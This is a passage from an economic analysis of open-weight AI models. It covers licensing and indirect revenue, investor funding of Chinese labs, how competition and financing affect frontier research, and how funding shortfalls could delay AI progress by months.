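Licensing fees are the newest source of revenue. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, a business that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3. Z.ai has a revenue-sharing agreement with Amazon, which began offering GLM-5.3 in October. If DeepSeek collected a tenth of what its customers now pay other hosts, its income from model access would more than double.

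Developers may not be able to enforce such terms. American copyright law generally requires a human author, and an automated process produces a model's weights, so copyright may not protect them. A developer would also struggle to find out who is running its model and how much they earn from it. The K3 licence exempts companies that use the model internally.

The fifth stream is indirect revenue, which comes from other products that the model helps to sell. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew 45% in the second quarter of 2026, to $7.1 billion. This quarterly revenue was almost three times the annual run rate of its model sales. ByteDance's video model, Seedance, has made short online dramas much cheaper to produce. About 128,000 came out in the first quarter of 2026, more than 95% of them AI-generated, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025. Their producers buy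 advertising on ByteDance's apps to find viewers, and this spending peaked at around 120 million yuan a day.

### Giving a model away to sell something else

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When printers get cheaper, people buy more ink, so an ink company gains if printers become a commodity, and it may even give printers away. The programmer Joel Spolsky popularised the idea among software companies in 2002, and people now usually call it commoditizing the complement. Models are complements to chips and cloud computing because models run on them.

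Suppose a free model costs *T* to train and leads people to spend an extra *D* on computing. A supplier that gets a share *s* of that spending and keeps a fraction *c* of it as profit gains from paying for the model if

*s* × *c* × *D* > *T*

If training a model costs $1 billion and leads to $10 billion of extra spending, a supplier that makes a profit of 50 cents on the dollar needs a market share above 20% to earn back more than the training cost. A dominant chipmaker easily exceeds that share, but a small cloud company falls short and would do better to wait for someone else to pay for the training.

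Nvidia fits this description well, because it sells chips to most of the companies that host models and publishes its own open-weight family, Nemotron. If it keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it recovers the cost of a $1 billion model once the model leads to $1.7 billion of extra chip sales. But Nvidia gains most from a market with many well-funded buyers, so it also has a reason not to want the closed developers to run out of money. They account for much of the demand for its chips, directly or through cloud companies, and Nvidia owns shares in Anthropic.

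Meta had a similar reason for releasing its early Llama models, though its revenue came from advertising rather than chips. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so publishing Llama didn't undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta had depended on Apple's phones. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million H100 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, or 0.04% of Meta's revenue that year, although the experiments leading up to it would have cost more.

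That money brought Meta's Llama models much closer to the best models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* combines four benchmarks into a score that gives the best model of each era 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time. A year later, Llama 3.1 scored 86.

A country can do something similar with its industries on a larger scale. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that open models reinforce China's strength in manufacturing. In this view, China is trying to lead through widespread adoption and repeated improvement rather than a single breakthrough model. The paper leaves open whether China chose this approach or adapted to a shortage of chips.

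A company that gives models away for these reasons only needs them to be good enough for people to use, even if they aren't the best available. Models that good also put downward pressure on the price of routine work.

### Shareholders and a hedge fund

MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud or advertising business, so outside investors pay for most of their research. The four raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Rhodium Group reported by 凤凰网. The 2026 sum is twenty times the 2025 sum, but a quarter of what OpenAI raised in February 2026 alone.

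Z.ai's sale of new shares in July raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), enough to fund more than six years of research at its first-half rate of spending. It sold the shares at HK$1,588 each, nearly 14 times the January listing price of HK$116.2. The same number of shares would have raised less than $300 million at the January price. Z.ai's research budget for the next few years therefore depends more on its high share price in July than on revenue from its products.

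Investor sentiment is volatile. 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) reports that Zhipu's shares peaked at HK$2,980 in June and closed at HK$1,195 at the end of August. The launch of Kimi K3 in July cut the share price by 40% in two days, according to Gordon. Strong open models can evidently frighten investors in rival open-model makers at least as much as investors in OpenAI.

Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026, roughly 50 times its run-rate revenue. Huxiu contrasts such multiples with Anthropic's, which it puts at 21, and suggests that investors are paying in advance for usage that doesn't yet earn money. Company size explains much of the difference, though. Anthropic's multiple was 44 when its run-rate revenue was $1.4 billion, and Z.ai's was 46 in August, when it had slightly more revenue than that. Investors seem to have valued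 Moonshot and Z.ai much as they valued Anthropic when it was small, even though outside hosts can take the two Chinese companies' customers within days.

DeepSeek is unusual, at 163 times revenue on Rhodium's estimate, and its history is unusual too. Founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for its early research, so DeepSeek could publish R1 without first showing investors how it would make money. China Money Network reports that by September 2026 DeepSeek was preparing to list in Shanghai and appoint its first finance chief.

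Alibaba and Tencent can draw on income from shopping, games, advertising and cloud computing, but it no longer covers all their spending. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* finds that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to −16 billion in the first half of 2026. Rhodium concludes that continued expansion probably depends on the stock market. State funds supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, but Rhodium expects more aggressive state spending to go to chips, not to the companies training frontier models. If Chinese share prices fell sharply, it isn't obvious who would replace the funding that Z.ai or Moonshot would lose.

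### Why the supply of open models could shrink

Meta no longer publishes its newest weights. It had less reason to publish them once it began selling access to Muse Spark, because other companies could use published weights to undercut it.

Alibaba has moved in the same direction. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* reports that Lin Junyang, who led work on the company's Qwen models, left after clashing with chief executive Eddie Wu, who wanted to push harder to make money, while Lin believed in open release. But Wu has also credited open models with creating demand for Alibaba's cloud, so the company may well keep publishing some models while holding back the best.

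A stock market listing adds pressure from investors. Levi Li (2026), in *Z.ai widens lead over MiniMax*, reports that investors are asking which Chinese developers can turn spending on models into lasting revenue and the power to set prices. A developer that publishes its weights on the day of release has a weak case that it can do this, as with GLM-5.3-Flash. It could strengthen its case by delaying publication by a few months, keeping its largest model closed or charging the companies that host its models.

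Several developers have chosen to charge for their models. 钛媒体's *免费的代价* reports that licences at Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax are turning into tools for collecting money, and *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs calls the approach "paid weights". A host that must hand over 30% of its revenue has to raise its price by 43% to keep the same amount for itself. Closed developers could then charge more too. The model would still be available to download, but it would do much less to hold prices down.

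Developers are also raising prices. 虎嗅网's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026) puts the run-rate revenue of the main Chinese model companies at nearly $13 billion in August, up from $4 billion in December 2025, and attributes the growth to higher prices rather than discounts. DeepSeek raised some prices three- to twelvefold without an obvious loss of usage. Higher prices for open models count against the starvation hypothesis by reducing the pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI, but they also support it by giving the models' makers more money to train the next one.

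Another possible limit is that open models may partly depend on closed ones. Training a model on another model's answers, called distillation, is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, though analysts say distillation isn't the only explanation for their progress. Scarce chips have also forced Chinese developers to become efficient.

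To the extent that the accusation is right, closed developers could lengthen their lead by detecting and blocking the accounts that collect their models' answers. A developer that relies on distillation would also struggle to overtake the model it learns from, but it could still greatly reduce closed developers' margins without catching up. If shrinking margins halved the pace of progress at the frontier and open models stayed four months behind, the difference in quality would halve, and customers would pay an even smaller premium for the closed model.

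### Strong releases and a short gap

So far, the retreat has not stopped the release of strong open models. In January 2026 Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie warned that the gap with the United States "may actually be widening", according to The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains*. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and K3 came out a month later. Axios notes that this was ten weeks after Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

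New developers are also releasing models. Meituan, best known for food delivery, trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 and says it used only Chinese-made chips. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likens the latest entrants to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash building language models. Companies like these can fund research with money from their other businesses, so they may keep publishing even if Z.ai's shareholders lose patience.

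How far open models trail closed ones depends on the measure. Epoch AI at first found an average lag of three months on its index of general capability, and later put the average since January 2026 at four months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), which uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, puts the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the October lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

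*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer lag may be closer to what customers see in their own work. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Private tests on models from late 2026 would help check the three-month figure.

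Zhang and colleagues estimate that losing one month of a four-month lead lowers the premium a closed developer can charge from 3.8 times the open price to 2.7 times.

In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert writes that open models have historically lagged closed ones by six to 18 months. He calls the stability of this lag remarkable, given how much smaller the open developers' budgets are. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he says the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. The finances of MiniMax and Z.ai support this view, since neither could have funded its research for long from what it earned.

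Closed developers would still face pressure on their prices if most of these companies failed. The best open model limits what they can charge, so one committed publisher is enough, and staying close behind the leading models is fairly cheap. Z.ai's research compute in early 2025 cost about $370 million a year, less than a tenth of Anthropic's. Alibaba, Nvidia or Amazon could afford that indefinitely if the model brought in enough cloud or chip sales. But the publisher would have to keep releasing new models. If every developer stopped releasing weights, existing models would stay free to use, but at the current pace of progress a four-month lead for closed models would grow to sixteen months after a year.

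## Whether squeezed companies do less research or more

Price pressure leaves a developer with less money for research, but it can also give the developer more reason to do it, because a better model is one of the few ways to raise prices again. Economists have studied both effects in other industries for decades, and Kenneth Arrow described early versions of both in a 1962 article.

### Why outside money costs more for research

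Suppose a company has a research project that should return 15% a year. If it can fund the project from its own profits, and its owners accept a 10% return on those profits, it goes ahead. If the profits disappear and new investors require 18%, it drops the project. *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* (Hall and Lerner, 2009) reviews the evidence for such a gap between the returns required on internal and external funds, and the reasons for it.

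Managers usually know more than investors about whether a project will work, and investors who can't tell good projects from bad ones charge a premium on all of them. A company could explain its plans in more detail, but its competitors would learn from that too. Research results are also very uncertain, and sometimes a few successes earn so much of the total profit that the usual ways of pricing risk stop working. Lenders want collateral, but half or more of ordinary research spending goes to pay scientists and engineers, who take much of what they know with them when they leave. In a study of 32 countries, Brown, Martinsson and Petersen found that better access to the stock market raised research spending but that better-developed credit markets did not.

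AI research gives lenders more collateral than most research does. Much of the money buys chips that another company could use, so lenders will finance them, though they would never finance a chemist's salary. Investors can also try a finished model. Outside money should therefore be cheaper for a frontier developer than for a young drug company, although neither advantage helps much with an idea that may take three years to work.

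A fall in profit doesn't reduce every company's research. Suppose two companies each have research projects that cost 15 in total and are all worth doing with internal money. One earns 40, so it can still fund all of them if its profit falls by 4. The other earns 10 and raises 5 from outside. After the same fall it would have to raise 9 to fund everything, and if each extra unit of outside money costs more than the last, it drops its least promising projects. Alphabet was like the richer company until 2026, while OpenAI has always been in a worse position than the poorer one.

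### The American research boom of the 1990s

The best-known evidence that finance affects corporate research comes from American technology companies. *Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) covers listed companies from 1990 to 2004. According to *Equity Financing and Innovation* (Martinsson, 2009), which repeated the study for Europe, the American sample includes seven high-tech sectors, among them drugs, software and electronic components, and counts a company as young for 15 years after its share price first appears in a standard database. Young companies spent an average of 19.4% of their assets on research each year and raised the equivalent of 26.8% by selling shares. Mature companies spent 9.8% on research and sold very few shares.

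Research and cash flow could rise together even if money were no obstacle, since a company with good prospects tends to have more of both. The study therefore starts from a model of how a company with all the money it wanted would spread its research over time, then tests whether cash flow and share sales help predict research beyond what the model does. They did for young companies but not for mature ones. The effects were large enough for changes in the supply of finance to explain most of the 1990s boom.

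The boom ended after share prices fell. American research spending declined in 2002 for the first time in almost 50 years, according to the US National Science Foundation's *Research and Development*, and started growing again a year later. Brown and Petersen (2007), in *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector*, found that research at newly listed manufacturers rose and fell with their share sales, while research at established companies in the same six industries hardly changed. This difference makes it less likely that research rose and fell simply because everyone became more and then less excited about the technology, though the newcomers may have been working on more speculative ideas.

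Companies don't always spend cheap equity on research. Martinsson found that newly listed British companies did more research when they sold more shares. Newly listed companies in nine continental countries also sold many shares in the late 1990s, but their research rose and fell with cash flow rather than share sales.

Anthropic and SpaceX, which both listed in 2026, would count as young in the American study. So would Meta for a few more months, because it listed in 2012, even though it makes billions of dollars of profit every quarter. Age is evidently an imperfect proxy for dependence on outside money. OpenAI wouldn't have qualified even if it had been listed, because the study left out companies with negative cash flow over the whole period. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's sales didn't even cover its costs other than research.

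### Why the effect can be hard to see

Hall and Lerner call the evidence for large companies mixed. Research tends to follow cash flow more closely in the United States and Britain than in continental Europe. This may mean that British and American companies are short of money, or only that they react faster to signs of demand. Hall and Lerner say the ideal test would be to give companies extra cash for reasons unrelated to their prospects and see how they used it. American pension rules have done nearly the reverse by forcing some companies to pay more into their pension funds. Brown, Martinsson and Petersen (2010) report in *Do Financing Constraints Matter for R&D?* that Joshua Rauh studied these payments in 2006 and found no effect on research.

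A study of companies in 16 European countries from 1995 to 2007 suggests that many other studies miss the effect of tight finances on research because companies save. Losing and replacing researchers is expensive, so companies build up cash in good years to keep research steady in bad ones. The usual method showed almost no link between cash flow and research, but a clear link appeared once the study accounted for share sales and changes in cash holdings. The link was strongest among young and small companies. Young companies often held two to three times their annual research spending in cash.

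Anthropic has saved on a much larger scale. After it went public, it had enough money to pay for more than six years of compute at its third-quarter 2026 rate, though it has promised much of that money to suppliers. These savings, like its long compute contracts, could hide for a year or two how lower margins affect its research.

Companies also choose what to cut. *Research and/or Development?* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) studied American companies whose long-term debts happened to fall due in 2008, when new loans were scarce and expensive. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's refinancing needs, relative to its cash, led to an 8% cut in research and development. Nearly all of the cut fell on research, the search for new knowledge, rather than development, which applies existing knowledge to new products. The companies' patent output, weighted by citations from later patents,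 declined after three to five years.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe think that companies protected development partly to keep up with their rivals. A company's own debts hardly affected its development spending, but that spending fell when companies with similar technology were short of money. A frontier developer that behaved like this would keep releasing models on schedule and drop its more speculative experiments, and customers might not notice for years. But cheap open models could reduce development too, because they lower prices for every closed developer at once, and a developer has less to keep up with when its rivals are also cutting back.

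### When a poorer company has more to gain

Arrow argued that a monopolist has less incentive to innovate than a newcomer. Suppose the monopolist earns a profit of 10 and a better product would raise it to 14. The invention is worth only 4 to the monopolist, because most of the new profit replaces profit it already had. A newcomer that could take over the whole market with the same invention would gain 14. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

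The incentive to do research is profit after success minus profit without it. Competition can therefore strengthen the incentive by destroying what a company would earn if it stood still:

Weak competition: 10 with a better model − 7 without one = 3

Strong competition: 8 with a better model − 2 without one = 6

A project that costs 5 is worth doing only when competition is strong, even though strong competition leaves the company poorer whether or not the project succeeds. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). They expect it among companies with similar technology. A company that has fallen behind does less research when competition is strong, because it earns little anyway and competition mostly reduces what it would gain by catching up.

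This seems to contradict jessicata's model, in which better open models never strengthen a developer's reason to upgrade. But that model has only one closed developer. Suppose instead that two developers sell equally good models, worth 10 a day to each customer, and avoid a price war, while a free open model is worth 4. Customers will pay up to 6 for a closed model, so the developers earn an average of 3 each per customer. If either upgraded to a model worth 13, the other would cut its price as far as it could. The leader could then charge only 3, the value of its lead, and would be no better off.

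Now let the open model improve.

| Value of open model | Profit without upgrading | Profit after upgrading | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At first, the open model takes away the profit that two well-matched developers could share without upgrading, which gives each a reason to move ahead. Once it overtakes their existing models, it also reduces the value of upgrading. If the developers had competed on price from the start, they would already have earned nothing without an upgrade, so the open model would have made no difference until it overtook them.

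### The inverted U

Aghion and colleagues also found an inverted U in British data, with innovation rising and then falling as competition increased. They measured innovation by counting the patents of 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994, weighting each patent by its citations. They measured competition in an industry as one minus the average profit margin, after allowing for the cost of capital.

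Their preferred estimates put the peak at a margin of a little over 5%. By the same estimates, an industry with a 10% margin would produce about 36% fewer weighted patents than it would at the peak, and an industry with a 1% margin about 31% fewer. The curve was steeper in industries where companies were similarly productive.

Successful inventions can themselves reduce competition, so Aghion and colleagues also used policy changes that had little to do with innovation, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market. The curve barely changed. They found the same shape for research spending, but in a much smaller sample and without statistical significance. This is a drawback here because the starvation hypothesis is about spending.

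Frontier AI is hard to place on the curve. Anthropic's operating margin for the first nine months of 2026 was about −4%, which would put it beyond perfect competition. Its gross margin, perhaps 85% in the first half of the year, would put it close to monopoly. Operating margin is a poor measure of competition for companies that lose money because they spend heavily on research, since they look the same as companies whose rivals have undercut them.

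The theory behind the curve has a similar problem. Aghion and colleagues assume that when a leader moves further ahead, its rival automatically learns the leader's previous technology, so in their model a company that is one step ahead does no research. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept spending while ahead of open models, presumably because they also compete with each other and Google. The theory may be more useful for its result that easier copying keeps companies closer together, so that innovation peaks at a higher level of competition. If open weights help developers learn from one another, they could widen the range over which competition encourages research.

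### What Chinese imports did to Western research

The growth of Chinese manufacturing seems closer to the case of cheap open models, since established companies faced many cheaper substitutes within a few years. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, studied 12 European countries from 1996 to 2007. To isolate the effect of imports, they used the removal of quotas on particular products after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Prices and profits fell, but the companies most exposed to Chinese imports innovated more. Together with a shift towards technologically advanced companies, this seemed to account for about 15% of Europe's technology upgrading between 2000 and 2007. Imports from rich countries had no effect on innovation.

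Bloom and colleagues explain the result with "trapped" factors, such as skilled workers who can't easily move to another company. When an old product stops making money, the company gives up less by moving these workers to a new one. Chips on long leases are similarly trapped. If a chip earns $5 an hour from customers and an experiment on it would be worth $3 an hour, the developer serves customers. If competition cuts those earnings to $2 and the developer has to pay the rent anyway, it should run the experiment. Lower prices would then increase research until the lease ended and the developer had to decide whether to pay for another chip.

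American companies reacted very differently. *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used three decades of patents and found that Chinese competition reduced their sales, profitability, research spending and patenting. It also found that the harm was greater among companies that had been less profitable to begin with, as one would expect if a lack of money was the problem. A 2016 version of the study concluded that companies responded mainly by scaling back their operations worldwide.

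The two continents may have differed, but the European result also looks less secure now. In *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, Campbell and Mau (2020) found coding errors in an important check of the patent results. A summary of the re-analysis in FREE Policy Briefs concludes that Chinese competition probably didn't significantly increase European innovation, though it calls for more research. The American evidence seems the better guide to what happens to an average company when cheap substitutes arrive.

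Frontier developers differ from the average company, though. Many American manufacturers couldn't have matched Chinese costs whatever they invented, so more research wouldn't have helped them compete. A developer with a four-month lead can still charge more than three times the price of the best open model.

### Retreat or escalation after the price cuts

Developers of closed models have close rivals as well as a premium to win. Imitation is also unusually cheap. Surveys cited by Hall and Lerner found that imitating a new product in manufacturing could cost as much as 50–75% of what the original invention cost. Z.ai, by contrast, has kept up while spending less than a tenth as much as Anthropic on research compute.

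These are good conditions for the escape-competition effect, but open models may add little to it. Frontier models already lose nearly all of their market share within a year. If its closed rivals kept improving, a company that stopped improving its models would soon earn little even without competition from open models, unless the market grew fast enough to make up for the lost share. Further pressure from open models would then mainly reduce the reward for success.

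Developers have so far behaved as if they were escalating. They kept multiplying their compute budgets after DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025. In the quarter of the July 2026 price cuts, Anthropic paid extra to get more computing capacity at short notice. OpenAI had not visibly cut its research by early December, although it was struggling to fill a funding round.

Tunguz, a venture investor, thinks competition from open models keeps the race fast. He cites Moonshot's new attention architecture (a design for the part of a model that relates pieces of text to one another) and an industry "redoubling to catch up" with Anthropic's Fable. The architecture is a fair example of open developers inventing something themselves. But Fable is an expensive closed model, so the effort to match it shows rivals responding to quality rather than to low prices.

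Higher spending doesn't prove that price pressure encouraged it. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly, both companies had large reserves, and they had ordered much of their compute before prices fell. Young technology companies were also increasing their research in 1999, and many would have looked just as committed to it until they could no longer sell shares. A developer with stagnant sales and little cash would be a better test, but none of the leaders was in that position by December 2026.

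The theory predicts that developers further behind will give up first. SpaceX and Meta showed little sign of this, but their AI developers have a parent company to pay for them, which may matter more than their place in the race.

### When the prize is larger than the market

The companies in these studies mostly competed for markets that already existed. A developer that hopes to build transformative AI has another reason to do research:

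gain from research = extra profit on ordinary models + increase in the chance of the prize × value of the prize

Suppose $40 billion of research would bring in an extra $30 billion of profit on ordinary models. It would also raise the developer's chance of winning a $30 trillion prize by half a percentage point, which is worth $150 billion, for a total gain of $180 billion. If open models cut the extra profit on ordinary models to $10 billion, the total gain would still be $160 billion, four times the cost. Without the prize, the research wouldn't be worth doing in either case, because it would cost more than it brought in.

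Someone who believes numbers like these has little reason to care about the price of tokens, so the studies of competition and innovation are a poor guide to how much they want to spend. Open models could still weaken the incentive to do research by making the prize smaller. If developers expected a free copy of transformative AI to follow within months and reduce the prize to $3 trillion, half a percentage point would be worth $15 billion. Adding $10 billion of ordinary profit would bring the total gain to $25 billion, which is less than the cost of the research.

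A developer might instead expect the winner to extend its lead, for example because its AI systems would improve themselves faster than anyone could copy them. The developer would then expect to keep the gains if it won and to get almost nothing if a rival did. That would be an extreme form of the escape-competition effect, and the price of today's models would have little effect on how much research the developer wanted to do.

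The evidence on financing applies better to AI developers, at least in direction. A fall in profit reduces research at companies that have more worthwhile projects than they can fund themselves, and a developer that expects to gain $160 billion from $40 billion of research will nearly always be in that position. A larger prize makes it want more research than it can afford, so each dollar of lost profit means a dollar less for research unless savings or outside capital replace it. Investors who believe in the prize as strongly as the managers do will supply the money. If investors are less convinced and judge the developer partly by its sales, low prices could force it to cut research even though its managers want to do more. The size of the effect is much harder to estimate from this evidence, because the young companies of the 1990s typically sold shares worth about a quarter of their assets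 in a year, while Anthropic raised several times its annual revenue in 2026.

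## How far a funding shortfall would slow progress

A developer that runs short of money can do less research, but it can also limit free use, ration paying customers, or put off new capacity. Taking chips away from its researchers and using them to serve customers can raise money fastest, because the developer is already paying for the chips.

### Taking chips from researchers

If a developer has a gross margin of *m*, each dollar of serving compute brings in 1/(1 − *m*) dollars of revenue. When customers are waiting for capacity, moving a dollar's worth of chips from research to serving adds that much revenue without changing the compute bill. A developer with a 50% margin gains $2, and one with a 70% margin gains $3.33. Giving up the chips instead would save only $1, and only after the contract ended.

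Some people conclude that a leading developer could become profitable within months whenever it chose. They think it loses money only because it is growing. They argue that it bases the scale of this year's research on the much larger sales it expects next year, so if sales stopped growing, it could manage with less research and sell the spare capacity.

This was true of Anthropic in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill went on serving customers. That fits the $2.4 billion cost of serving that Kahn reports, and leaves about $6.5 billion for research. Kahn's own figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, is larger than the whole bill, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs. Each dollar of serving compute brought in about $6.80. At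 that rate, Anthropic could have closed its $693 million operating loss by moving about $100 million of compute, 1.6% of its research compute, from research to serving customers.

OpenAI could not have done the same in 2025, when each dollar it spent on serving brought in $1.75. If it had sold all of its estimated $10.6 billion of research compute to customers at the same prices, it would have earned another $18.5 billion and still lost $2.4 billion. Anthropic was in no better a position in the first half of that year, when each dollar of serving compute brought in only about $1.14, judging by the 1,300% rise in its revenue and the 135% rise in its cost of serving since then.

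Even a developer with high margins needs customers for the extra capacity. There were plenty in 2026, when demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But a developer that has lost customers to cheap open models may be unable to sell the capacity without cutting its prices again. Moving chips is therefore a better remedy when investors have lost interest than when customers have, and the starvation hypothesis begins with a loss of customers.

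Moving chips away from research also weakens the developer's later models. A frontier model loses nearly all of its market share within a year, so a developer that moved most of its research chips might have two or three very good quarters and then have little that customers would pay extra for.

### How developers have rationed compute

Most real cases so far come from a shortage of chips, not money, but the choices are similar. In spring 2026 Anthropic began counting Claude use between 5am and 11am Pacific time, when Europe and America are both at work, more heavily against subscribers' limits (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). Kim (2026), in *the great compute crunch*, describes heavy users who hit their limits after a few prompts and rearranged their working days around the resets.

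A company that rations use can lose customers to a competitor with spare capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that when Anthropic capped peak use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signalled that he would rather lose some customers temporarily than buy too much compute.

A source told Axios that Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours to save money. The peak lasts six hours a day, so chips that Anthropic needs for customers only at the peak are free for research during the other 18. A shortage would therefore slow research less than it would if Anthropic reserved a fixed share of its chips for customers.

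Spending less on free users is an obvious way to save money, but OpenAI has chosen to earn money from them instead. Kim reports that the company expects advertising in its chatbot to bring in $100 billion of revenue by 2030. Anthropic had so far ruled out advertising.

Putting off new capacity saves money more slowly. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments is subject to unmet conditions or belongs to contracts that can still be terminated, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due before October 2027. Some of the conditions depend on suppliers finding finance, sites or permits, so Anthropic can't simply decide to use them to cut spending.

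Some of the capacity will be late even without a funding shortfall. Parekh counts at least 47 large American data centre projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. If a site opens a year late for lack of electricity, a developer that couldn't have paid for it during that year loses no additional time.

### Turning money into months

Suppose research compute normally multiplies by *g* each year. A developer loses a fraction *c* of it once and then returns to its usual growth. It is now behind its old path by

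ln(1/(1 − *c*)) / ln *g* years

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that growth rate (*g* = 4), losing half of research compute delays progress by ln 2/ln 4 years, or six months. The 24% cut in the first worked example delays it by 2.4 months, and even a 90% cut delays it by only 20 months.

Slower growth does more damage in the end because the delay keeps increasing. If growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, the developer takes two years instead of one to quadruple its compute, so it is one year behind after two years and two years behind after four.

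Compute would keep growing even if spending were completely frozen, because AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. A fixed budget buys 1.3 times as much compute a year later, but each year of the freeze would still delay compute growth by nearly ten months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that a slowdown in compute needn't produce a "wall", since companies can keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

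These calculations are about research compute, while most published figures are for total compute. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. If that larger share was two thirds, research compute tripled in a year when total compute quadrupled. A funding shortfall could widen the difference between the two growth rates. Suppose a developer uses 50 units for research and 50 for customers, and can afford to double its total to 200. If customers need three times as much as before, they take 150, which leaves research with the same 50 units.

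More efficient serving has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much work. If the same developer's customer work stayed fixed, this would free about 22 of its 50 serving units for research, equal to three months of normal growth. But customers have been asking for far more work each year, which may use up the freed compute.

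### Better algorithms and AI researchers

Better methods let a developer get the same performance from less compute. Compute is quadrupling every year, so if better methods also made each chip three times as useful every year, "effective" compute would grow 12-fold a year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, halving compute would delay progress by ln 2/ln 12 of a year, or 3.3 months, instead of the six months implied by compute growth alone. If compute doubled each year for two years instead of quadrupling, the delay would be about seven months instead of twelve.

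But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which use compute. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on how much compute researchers have had, halving the compute eventually delays the whole path, and the delay is again six months. The actual delay is probably between three and six months.

AI systems that do research push the answer towards six. They run on the same chips as the experiments, so a chip shortage reduces the research workforce as well as the number of experiments. At October's rate of $2,400 a day, OpenAI's median researcher would use $600,000 worth of AI agents over 250 working days. Delaying one model also slows work on the next, because each model helps with the research for its successor.

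The agents could shorten the delay if a developer kept enough compute to run them. If they doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, so that each chip became nine times as useful every year, and the shortage didn't affect that rate, halving compute would cause a delay of only 2.3 months. Each month of delay would matter more, though, because more would happen in a month.

Developers can also choose which research to cut. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of the models it released. A developer could therefore keep funding its next model, drop the least promising experiments, and see little effect for a year.

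### What lower prices could cost Anthropic

The same method gives a rough estimate of how much price cuts at Anthropic would delay progress. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If research took the same share as in the first half of the year, it used about $7.2 billion of that. In the next table, all the lost revenue comes out of research compute, and sales volume does not change.

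| Price cut | Revenue lost in the quarter ($bn) | Share of research compute | Delay, algorithms slow too (months) | Delay, algorithms unaffected (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4%, Anthropic's own estimate | 0.6 | 8% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 24% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 47% | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 5.1 | 71% | 10.6 | 5.9 |

The price cuts that Anthropic reported for one quarter would have delayed it by about three weeks at most. If prices kept falling at the same rate relative to costs, the delays would add up.

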